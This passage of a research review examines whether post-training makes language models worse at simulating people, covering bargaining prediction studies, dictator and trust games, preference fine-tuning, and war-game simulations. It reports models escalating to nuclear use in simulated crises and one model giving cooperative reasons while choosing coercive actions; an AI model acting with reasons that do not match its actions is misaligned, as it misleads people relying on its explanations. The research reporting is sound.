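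Shapira and colleagues applied two filters to each group of games. They dropped a pair of models if either put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the permitted words. In the example above the total is 90%, which passes. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06 would give the same prediction of 0.40, but the model would be putting 90% of its probability on words that weren't permitted answers. They also dropped a pair if both models' predictions correlated below 0.3 with human decisions, reasoning that comparing two poor predictors yields mostly noise.

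### Base models ahead in every group of games

| Game | Human decisions | Pairs kept out of 120 | Base–aligned wins | Wins with no filters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 79 | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 36 | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 26 | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated games | 3,900 | 94 | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| Total | 10,050 | 235 of 480 | 213–22 | 380–100 |

The headline ratio of 9.7 to 1 depends partly on the filters, which removed more than half of the comparisons. Without the filters, the ratio is 3.8 to 1, still a large majority. The persuasion result is the most fragile, because somewhat looser filters shrink the base models' lead there to 39–28, which could be chance.

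A count of wins also gives small gaps the same weight as large ones. In bargaining, the gaps were often large. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.45 and the aligned version −0.03. In the repeated games, despite the 81–13 count, the median gap was only 0.04 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.11 for those with at least 14 billion. The gap also grew with size in bargaining, from 0.22 to 0.36, and in negotiation, from 0.35 to 0.43. This trend gives no sign that the problem will disappear with scale. However, the study tested only models with openly available weights, the largest of which had about 70 billion parameters.

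The comparisons are also not independent. The Qwen family supplies 97 of the 235, and some pairs share a model. For example, two base versions of CodeLlama-7B are compared with the same aligned version. Shapira and colleagues report a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the result is due to chance, but that figure assumes independence. A cruder test counts each family once. Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, from 17–0 for Llama to 5–3 for SmolLM. If base and aligned models were equally likely to win each family, base models would win all seven once in 128 times. The direction of the effect looks secure, but the reported probability is far too low.

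### Chat format and persona prompts

Aligned models normally receive prompts in a chat format, with markers that separate instructions, user and assistant, while base models receive plain text. The main comparison gave each model its usual format, so the format could have caused the difference. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which is unfamiliar to base models. Format may explain some of the original margin, but most of the advantage remains when both models receive the same format.

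Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 wordings of the prompt on bargaining and negotiation, ten of which produced enough usable pairs. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 100–6 when the prompt described a participant who wanted to maximise personal gain, 98–4 for one who valued fairness, and 102–4 for one who followed gut feelings. Both models in a pair received the same persona, so these counts show that personas did not close the gap, but they don't measure whether personas improved the aligned model's predictions.

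The standard prompt puts the model in the participant's role, so an aligned model might answer with its own preferred move instead of a forecast. The most informative alternative wording asked the model to predict what a participant had decided. That should have helped the aligned models if role confusion were the main problem, but base models still won 105–3. Asking for a percentage might have improved the aligned models' predictions, as it did for GPT-4 on survey questions, but none of the wordings did this.

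When the prompt ended in a plain "Answer:" instead of the unfinished structured line, the probability that base models assigned to the permitted words fell from about 90% to below 10%. Researchers who switch to a base model therefore need to format the prompt carefully.

The base models' lead held across almost all versions of the games. The main exception was bargaining in which Alice's money lost 20% of its value each round, where the lead narrowed to 10–7. In GLEE's persuasion games, the seller always knows the product's quality, and the versions differ in whether she knows how much a good product is worth to the buyer. Shapira and colleagues instead describe the difference as whether she knows the quality. They report a bigger lead when she does (29–2) than when she does not (32–14), and suggest that base models better capture the strategic use of information. Their label is probably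 a mistake, and if so, these results give the suggestion little support.

### Where aligned models win

In the first round, however, before the players have any history, aligned models won 61–32 in bargaining, 39–33 in negotiation and 30–23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining result is clearly beyond chance. From the second round on, base models won 82–4, 56–1 and 31–8 in the same three games. The rules and participants come from the same experiments, so differences between datasets can't explain the switch in bargaining.

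To see whether the absence of history was responsible, Shapira and colleagues tested the models on one-shot games, in which two players each choose one of two moves and never meet again. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) provided the data, which cover more than 2,400 computer-generated games and over 90,000 human decisions. The models now had to predict the share of people who chose each move. Aligned models won 57–14 and led in all 12 types of game. Their lead was narrowest in types such as chicken, where each player wants the other to give way (48–23).

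They also compared the predictions with each game's Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. In other games, players must randomise, and the equilibrium gives a probability for each move. Human choices correlated with these probabilities at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models', and the aligned model was closer to equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs. This comparison is the most direct evidence for a normative bias, since it measures the models against an explicit norm.

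The one-shot result has a serious problem, though. An appendix lists every model's correlation with human choices in these games, and all are within about 0.16 of zero. No pair in that list would pass the 0.3 filter, so the list can't be the source of a 57–14 result among 71 filtered pairs. The correlations are also lower than the equilibrium analysis implies. If a model resembled people only because both resembled equilibrium, its correlation with them should be about $0.41 \times 0.62 \approx 0.25$. Either the appendix contains an error or the two sets of results come from different analyses. Until Shapira and colleagues resolve the discrepancy, the one-shot reversal is provisional.

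In a later study, *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen2.5 model play 144 one-shot games, and the two chose almost identically. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training reliably moves models towards equilibrium in simple games, since one would expect such a shift to show in their play. But playing is a different task from predicting, and one pair of models can't overturn a result from 71 pairs. The two versions did differ internally. In the tuned model, the strength of an internal signal for the payoff incentive helped predict the choice beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted, while in the base model it did not.

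The final reversal occurs in choices made without an opponent. In each of 1,001 problems, about 30 people chose between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of \$10 (otherwise \$2) or an 80% chance of \$7 (otherwise \$1). Aligned models predicted the share of people choosing each lottery better than their unaligned counterparts in 62 of 90 pairs.

This advantage is very uneven across model families. In the appendix, aligned models lead in all nine Gemma pairs that meet the filters. Among the 29 such Qwen pairs, base models lead in 19, aligned models lead in seven, and three are tied to two decimal places. The Gemma base models did poorly, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.56, and post-training raised the correlations to between 0.43 and 0.70. Many of the larger Qwen base models already scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and post-training usually lowered their scores a little. Post-training may help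 models that handle the question format poorly and slightly harm those that already handle it well.

### Norms, skill or repetition

Shapira and colleagues use the reversals to argue against the most obvious alternative explanation, that post-training simply makes models worse at everything except assisting users. If that were true, aligned models would do worse than base models in every setting, and they do not. Some of the aligned models' bargaining scores also support the argument. The aligned version of Llama-3-70B scored −0.36, while its base version scored 0.35. A model that had lost its knowledge of bargaining would score near zero, whereas a strongly negative score means that its predictions are still related to people's decisions, but inversely.

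A selective loss of skill is harder to rule out. Instruction tuning gives a model practice with short, self-contained questions such as lotteries and one-shot games, while a long transcript of two players haggling looks more like the text that a base model learns to continue. Post-training could therefore make a model better at short problems and worse at tracking long histories, even without giving it a preference for norms. Shapira and colleagues come close to this explanation when they say that aligned models do well on lotteries because they understand the structure of the decision and follow instructions.

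Base models might also benefit from people's tendency to repeat their choices. In the persuasion and repeated games, the prompt includes the participant's earlier choices, and pretraining rewards continuing a pattern. A model that only repeated each person's last choice could gain an advantage from round two onwards, but it would have no earlier choice to repeat in round one. This would match the timing of the reversal even if the model had no grasp of retaliation or reputation. The explanation works less well for bargaining, where an acceptance ends the game, so all of a participant's earlier responses are rejections. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few pairs passed the filters for a test. Comparing the models with a rule that always predicts the participant's last choice would help to test this explanation.

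People's choices depend on history in ways that equilibrium theory leaves out. When a chat model made the first offer to a human in GLEE's bargaining game, that offer correlated at 0.63 with the chat model's final payoff. When the human went first, the correlation was 0.18. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to judge later offers against the first one. A base model could have learnt this pattern from written accounts of haggling, and a model that tends to give textbook answers could fail to reproduce it.

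The hypothesis requires people's behaviour to move away from norms as a game goes on, but this remains unproven. Shapira and colleagues measured the distance between human choices and equilibrium only in the one-shot games. Even there the fit is moderate, since a correlation of 0.62 accounts for about 38% of the variation. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* stresses that equilibrium is a limited explanation of what people do.

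"Normative" can mean either equilibrium play or socially approved play, and the two often conflict. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as a clash between individual incentives and social efficiency. A player defects in equilibrium, though most people would praise her for cooperating. In the bargaining example above, Bob gets 17% in equilibrium but about half under a fair split.

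If preference training biases models towards behaviour that people approve of, they should predict too much cooperation and too little revenge. The direct evidence, however, is of a shift towards equilibrium play, which in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means more defection. Approval bias can't explain that shift alone, so something else, such as better reasoning about payoffs, would also have to be moving the models towards equilibrium. If a bias towards either approved behaviour or equilibrium play counts as support, the hypothesis can accommodate almost any result.

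Aligned models lean towards approved behaviour if they predict more cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than people show, and towards equilibrium if they predict more defection. Correlations and win counts can't reveal the direction of these errors, because they discard the average level of the predictions. The same models might lean one way in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other way in bargaining.

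The direction in which post-training shifts a model may also depend on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference. Instruction tuning made Llama models, and to a lesser degree Qwen models, more likely to side with the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norm. Social norms are very different from bargaining strategy, but the result makes it less likely that post-training pushes all models towards the same idea of proper behaviour.

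Nobody seems to have repeated the 120-pair comparison. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, a much larger benchmark that includes both the repeated and the one-shot games. It supports the finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, but it found this loss in every domain, including risky choice, where Shapira and colleagues found a gain. The two studies use different scores. Binz and colleagues measure how much probability a model gives to each human response, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. An aligned model could rank lotteries in the right order, and so score better on correlation, while being far too sure of each answer.

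## Generosity, trust and cooperation when the model plays

Most simulations ask a model to play rather than to predict, and two simple games show how differently from people it can play.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The recipient cannot retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator gives nothing. People give about 28% on average, according to a 2011 meta-study that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) cite in *Benevolent Dictators?*

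In the trust game, an investor can keep her money or hand it to a trustee. If she hands it over, it grows, and the trustee then shares the proceeds or keeps them all. An investor who expects the trustee to be selfish never invests. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) takes its human figures from an earlier experiment in which 112 people played a version with two options at each step. On average, people invested 44% of the time and shared 33% of the time.

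### Even splits and small changes of wording

Einwiller and colleagues asked eight chat models to divide \$10 with another participant, using ten neutral wordings, each run ten times. The typical answer was an even split, which gives away almost twice as much as the human average. When models departed from an even split, they mostly gave more. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away the larger part, while Qwen 2.5 7B, the main exception, tended to keep more.

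The models can also vary much less than people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave \$50 out of \$100 in all 100 runs. Across five decisions in four games, the standard deviation of its choices averaged 5% of the available range, compared with 23% for people. But Llama-3.1-8B, also a chat model, averaged 22%, so post-training does not always remove this variation.

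Some models' generosity depends heavily on details that should not matter. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Switching between short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little for most models. Long prompts written for the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini clearly more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". Gemini gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout.

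The format of the answer matters too. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* replaced an open question with a list of 21 options, and the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. Adding a persona, such as an occupation or an age, changed the average significantly in 36% of tests. A figure for a model's generosity therefore means little without the exact prompt.

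Einwiller and colleagues suggest several reasons for the even splits, including alignment training, a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer, and the absence of any self-interest. They did not test base models, so they could not tell these explanations apart. The last would apply even to a model without safety training, since a model loses nothing by giving away \$10.

### Two OpenAI models with opposite errors

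Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini play three games, with six sets of payoffs per game and 50 runs per set. The games were the trust game, an ultimatum game with a choice between an even and an uneven offer, and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

| Choice, as a percentage of decisions | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
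|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust game: invest | 44 | 97 | 0 |
| Trust game: share the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate as first player | 30 | 97 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ultimatum game: offer an even split | 51 | 96 | 2 |
| Ultimatum game: accept an uneven offer | 91 | 92 | 100 |

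OpenAI trains both GPT-4o and o3-mini to decline dangerous requests, yet GPT-4o was far too cooperative and o3-mini far too selfish, so safety training alone does not determine which way a model errs.

GPT-4o also hardly reacted to the stakes. The share of people who invested ranged from 18%, when the trustee had most to gain by keeping everything, to 62%, while GPT-4o invested 94% to 100% of the time. In the ultimatum game, it rejected very unequal offers more often than people did. When offered 15 points out of 100, it accepted 54% of the time, compared with 81% for people. Refusing meant giving up only 5 points, because both players still received 10. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, a slightly later version of GPT-4o was willing to accept \$1 out of \$100 in every run.

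The table's comparison with people is weakened by the prompts, which told the models to decide on the basis of what would maximise their points. The original instructions for people did not do this, so o3-mini may have acted selfishly partly because it was following the prompt. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original instructions instead, its rate of cooperation with a partner who had just defected rose from 2% to 95%. Their trust-game prompt, as printed, also contradicts itself by stating that the second player has no choice after "left" and then listing payoffs that depend on what that player chooses after "left". The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt does not have this flaw and produced the same pattern, so confusion probably doesn't fully explain the trust-game result.

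GPT-4o also predicted how other participants would behave. It predicted that 59% would invest and 64% would share, which was too optimistic but much closer to the human figures than its own choices were. In the ultimatum game, its prediction of 63% acceptance was less accurate than its own acceptance rate of 92%, which nearly matched people's. Asking a model to predict others' choices instead of making its own can reduce the error, but not in every game.

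### From choices to preferences

To summarise these differences, Lu and colleagues estimated how much weight each player seems to put on different motives. Let $V(x,y)$ be the points that a player can expect from strategy $x$ if the other player follows strategy $y$, and let $\hat y$ be what she expects the other to do. Her utility is

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,V(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,V(x,x) - \alpha\,B - \beta\,A$$

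where $B$ is the number of points by which she expects to end up behind and $A$ the number by which she expects to end up ahead, each counted as zero when it does not apply. The weight $\alpha$ measures envy and $\beta$ measures guilt. The weight $\kappa$ measures what economists call Kantian morality, after the idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. It multiplies $V(x,x)$, the points she would earn if the other player followed her own strategy. The method assumes that players choose strategies with higher utility more often, and finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

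The estimated weight on guilt was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Suppose a trustee can share, which gives both players 50 points, or keep everything, which gives her 80 and the investor 20, a lead of 60. Leaving aside the small Kantian weight, keeping everything is worth $80 - 0.24 \times 60 = 65.6$ to a trustee with the human weight, more than the 50 she gets from sharing. With GPT-4o's weight, it is worth $80 - 0.61 \times 60 = 43.4$, so sharing is better.

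GPT-4o's estimated envy was 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people, and its Kantian weight was 0.05, compared with 0.10. Lu and colleagues treat these figures as a summary of behaviour rather than a measurement of motives, partly because GPT-4o's choices varied little.

### Training a rational and a moral player

Lu and colleagues then tried to give GPT-4o new preferences through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples. They defined two target players:

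$$u_{\text{rational}} = V(x,\hat y) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{moral}} = \tfrac12 V(x,\hat y) + \tfrac12 V(x,x)$$

One of their examples shows how the two differ. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. A player is equally likely to move first or second, and expects others to behave like the people in the experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% when moving second after the first player cooperated, and 11% when moving second after the first player defected.

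As second player, the rational type always defects, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. As first player, she compares

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$$
$$\text{defect: } 0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$$

and cooperates, in the hope that the other player will too. Moving second earns her $0.33 \times 90 + 0.67 \times 38 = 55.16$ on average, so the whole strategy is worth 51.16.

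The moral type also asks what would happen if both players followed the same strategy. If both cooperated first but betrayed a cooperator, one would get 90 and the other 34, an average of 62. If both returned cooperation, each would get 81. Returning cooperation lowers her own expected points slightly, from 51.16 to 49.68, but raises her total utility:

$$\text{betray: } \tfrac12(51.16) + \tfrac12(62) = 56.58$$
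$$\text{return cooperation: } \tfrac12(49.68) + \tfrac12(81) = 65.34$$

She therefore returns cooperation, and still defects against a defector.

Each player's training set had 400 such examples with reasoning and different payoffs, all from this one game. The training worked well in that game. The rational version of GPT-4o never returned cooperation, whereas the original did so 98% of the time. The moral version returned it 89% of the time. The main exception was a game in which mutual cooperation paid each player 45 but a lone defection paid the two an average of 50, which is where the moral formula itself stops favouring cooperation.

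The new preferences carried over only partly to other games. The rational version shared the proceeds in 55% of trust games, though a selfish trustee would never share. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with only 10. Lu and colleagues conclude that cues about the agent's identity had limited impact, but without them the rational version shared in only 9% of trust games.

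Bringing the model's estimated weight on guilt close to the human value did not make it play like a person. The weight fell to 0.22, compared with 0.24 for people, but the model invested every time, while fewer than half of people did.

A persona prompt changed the model's choices less than fine-tuning on a few hundred examples did. When told to act as a purely self-interested participant, the original GPT-4o still shared in 97% of trust games and returned cooperation every time.

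The training also affected safety. On a set of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84 and the original 0.22, where 1 is safest. The fine-tuned model still answered 96% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. None of the 400 training examples concerned safety, so training on social choices can apparently change refusals. This makes it more plausible that refusal training could change social choices, but the experiment did not test that. GPT-4o had already been through preference and safety training when Lu and colleagues started, and they had no base version to compare it with, so they could not find out where its generosity came from.

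### Training on accounts of what users want

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's trust in people without showing it how to play any game. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight chat model, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. Users mostly want to help others in the prosocial set of documents and to exploit others in the antisocial set. The two sets describe the same tasks and settings, and each contains about 11 million words. Neither is safety training, since the documents describe users' motives instead of showing how an assistant should respond.

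In the trust game, each model had \$10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Most prompts included a record of how the other player had treated earlier partners.

| Other player and record | Prosocial version sent | Antisocial version sent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unspecified person, ten reciprocal exchanges | about \$8.6 | \$7.3 |
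| User of an AI assistant, ten reciprocal exchanges | about \$8.6 | \$3.7 |
| Unspecified person, ten exploitative exchanges | \$4.3 | \$0.08 |
| Random device, ten reciprocal exchanges | \$8.9 | \$9.0 |
| Random device, ten exploitative exchanges | \$5.4 | \$7.2 |

A good record almost eliminated the gap for an unspecified person, but not for a user of AI assistants, the group the documents described. The antisocial version sent plenty of money to a random device with a bad record, so its behavior reflected distrust of people rather than a general tendency to keep money.

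After a record of three exploitative exchanges, both versions sent nothing, but after a record of ten, the prosocial version sent \$4.3. A sensible person would be unlikely to trust a partner more after seeing more exploitation, which suggests that the transfers partly reflect the form of the prompt.

With no record, both fine-tuned versions sent more than the original Qwen model. Documents about exploitative users seem unlikely to make a model more trusting, so part of the change may come from the fine-tuning itself, whatever the documents contained. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, the antisocial version sent an unfamiliar person \$1.1, the original \$2.3 and the prosocial version \$3.4, which is the expected order. The Qwen result suggests that any simple before-and-after comparison, including one between a base model and its aligned version, may mix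 the effect of the training content with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Comparing two trained versions that differ only in content avoids this problem.

Kumar and colleagues also had groups of five models share a simulated lake, where the fish stock doubles each month up to a limit and overfishing destroys it. Groups of five original models always sustained the lake for the full 12 months. With one antisocial member, all 15 groups failed, and with one prosocial member, 14 of 15 succeeded. If post-training removes a selfish minority from a simulated population, the simulation could miss collapses that minority would cause. However, groups made up entirely of prosocial versions lasted the full year in only 6 of 15 runs, so more prosocial training did not guarantee more cooperation. None of these games had human players, so the results show that trust can shift but don't show which version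 is closest to people.

### Where models match people across 144 games

Games that pit kindness against self-interest may exaggerate the overall difference between models and people. Ferraz and colleagues compared the choices of four models with 64,944 human choices in all 144 games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties. The models were Qwen2.5-72B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. None of them is among the strongest models today.

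The models resembled people most closely in how they responded to complexity. People chose the move that game theory recommends less often in more complex games, with a correlation of −0.44 between complexity and recommended play. The correlation was between −0.40 and −0.42 for the Qwen and Llama models, but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, which chose the recommended move most often. Complex games also tend to offer smaller rewards for the recommended move, and after adjusting for this, only Llama still showed a clear decline.

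The models without reasoning training were about twice as sensitive to payoff differences as people were, whereas GPT-4o was less sensitive to incentives than people in the trust game. Insensitivity to incentives is therefore not a general trait of chat models.

Some games have two equilibria, and the players need to settle on the same one. People's choices would have matched in 47% to 53% of such games, and GPT-OSS's in 44% to 56%. Two players tossing coins would match half the time, so the similar rates may not show that GPT-OSS chooses as people do. The other models' choices would have matched in only 17% to 33%.

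The two Qwen versions agreed in 96% of trials, perhaps partly because both received plain text instead of the chat format. Without that format, any generosity tied to the role of assistant may not have appeared. To test whether post-training makes models generous, researchers could run the dictator and trust games on base models and their aligned versions in both formats. To test whether safety training in particular has this effect, they would also need a version that had received all of the post-training except the safety examples.

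## Escalation and restraint in simulated international crises

War games test the effects of safety training more directly than lotteries or dictator games, in which no choice is dangerous. Players act as national leaders or their advisers in a crisis, and their options usually include threats and military strikes, which resemble what safety training teaches models to avoid. If this training makes simulated people too gentle, the effect should be easy to see in war games.

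### One base model among four chat models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put a base model and four chat models in charge of simulated countries. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation named after a colour. Some nations wanted to overturn the existing world order and others wanted to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a menu of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for all the nations. The prompt described the models' actions as having real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

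Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$. De-escalation scores −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's escalation score for a day is the sum of its actions' scores, so one act of posturing (4) and one conventional attack (28) give a score of 32.

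The table shows each model's results, averaged over ten runs, in the scenario that began without conflict. The middle columns are percentages of all actions.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear | Mean score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 base model | 11.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
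| Llama-2-70B-chat | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

The base model's nuclear rate was about the same when the simulation began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and no chat model's rate went above about 0.2% in any scenario.

The mean score doesn't reflect this difference, since GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the base model. The score adds up actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many. The base model averaged 20 nuclear actions per run, compared with about one for GPT-3.5. Judging by the reported counts, nuclear actions account for about 11 of the base model's 19 points but less than one of GPT-3.5's 21, and posturing accounts for about half of GPT-3.5's points.

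The base model lacked instruction tuning as well as safety training, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also received less information than the other models, because the list of past actions did not fit into its shorter context window. Some of its violent actions may also have been selected with little reasoning. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." If two of the 27 available actions were nuclear, random choice alone would produce a nuclear attack rate of about 7%. The base model's choices weren't entirely random, though, since about a fifth of its actions were messages.

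All of the chat models built up their armed forces in every scenario, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in the scenario without an initial conflict.

Nobody ran this simulation with people. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models were. If so, post-training probably made GPT-4 more like a person in its use of nuclear weapons, the opposite of what Shapira and colleagues found for predictions of bargaining. But a chat model could still be more aggressive than people, or more restrained in some other respect, and finding out would require running the simulation with human players.

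### Experts and students as the benchmark

The best human benchmark comes from *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they planned a response. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions.

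GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games from the same briefings. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team and then the team's decisions. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is a lenient standard with 48 human teams. Still, the newer models were no closer to the experts than GPT-3.5.

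The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. After a cautious first move, human teams acted aggressively in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

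Small changes to the simulation shifted the models' aggressiveness, which Lamparth and colleagues measured as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. The models chose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a discussion first than when they stated a team's decisions directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts were. Adding a list of presidential priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though the list included avoiding escalation (in third place, after protecting American lives and the ships).

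More basically, the models failed to simulate differences between people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Preference training could plausibly produce this agreeableness, but the study had no base model for comparison.

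*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with a weaker benchmark, graduate students in four classroom simulations. It tested six chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. Three of the simulations were about international rivalries and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played a government or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from short menus. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

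With three to six options per menu, random picks would agree with the students about 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round figures are no better than chance. But the students had heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again, while the models were prompted to give their choices for both rounds, and for every country, in a single reply. The prompt also addressed the model as a think-tank analyst rather than a leader with rivals. Agreement may therefore have fallen more because the models lacked information than because of any trained reluctance. Only one student group played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

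Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so a faithful simulation should show some escalation. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, with little openly adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues worry that such models can't represent leaders who think in terms of power. That may be true, but they did not analyse the students' explanations in the same way, and the most common category in their analysis, "strategic stability and de-escalation", also covers deterrence. A model can also give cooperative-sounding reasons while choosing coercive actions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did within a single round when it played the United States in a simulated dispute over Greenland (*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, 2026).

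### Frontier models in nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, who had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

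At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in every game. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use, in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Payne's counts include those two accidents, so the figures for lesser nuclear use may also include uses that no model chose.

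No model ever chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, using tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and losing every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne suggests that RLHF had made it a "conditional pacifist", reluctant to escalate unless it faced certain defeat. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The difference may also have come from other features of the scenarios that had deadlines. Claude has also had preference and safety training, yet it issued strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games.

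The roles encouraged aggression. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant style, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Post-training teaches models both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and these aims can conflict in a game like this, where a model may escalate because it is playing its assigned role well.

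Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises faced real deaths. Payne did not have people play the same game, which would have been a fairer comparison. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games played only by models provide data on models and little evidence about human decisions in a crisis. They suspect that the escalation comes from the training text, because published nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. That text would affect base models too, so removing the safety training would not necessarily produce a more realistic leader.

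A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended either threatening or using nuclear weapons from 8% of the time for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

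Part of the contrast with Payne's results is arithmetic. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. Even if each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in

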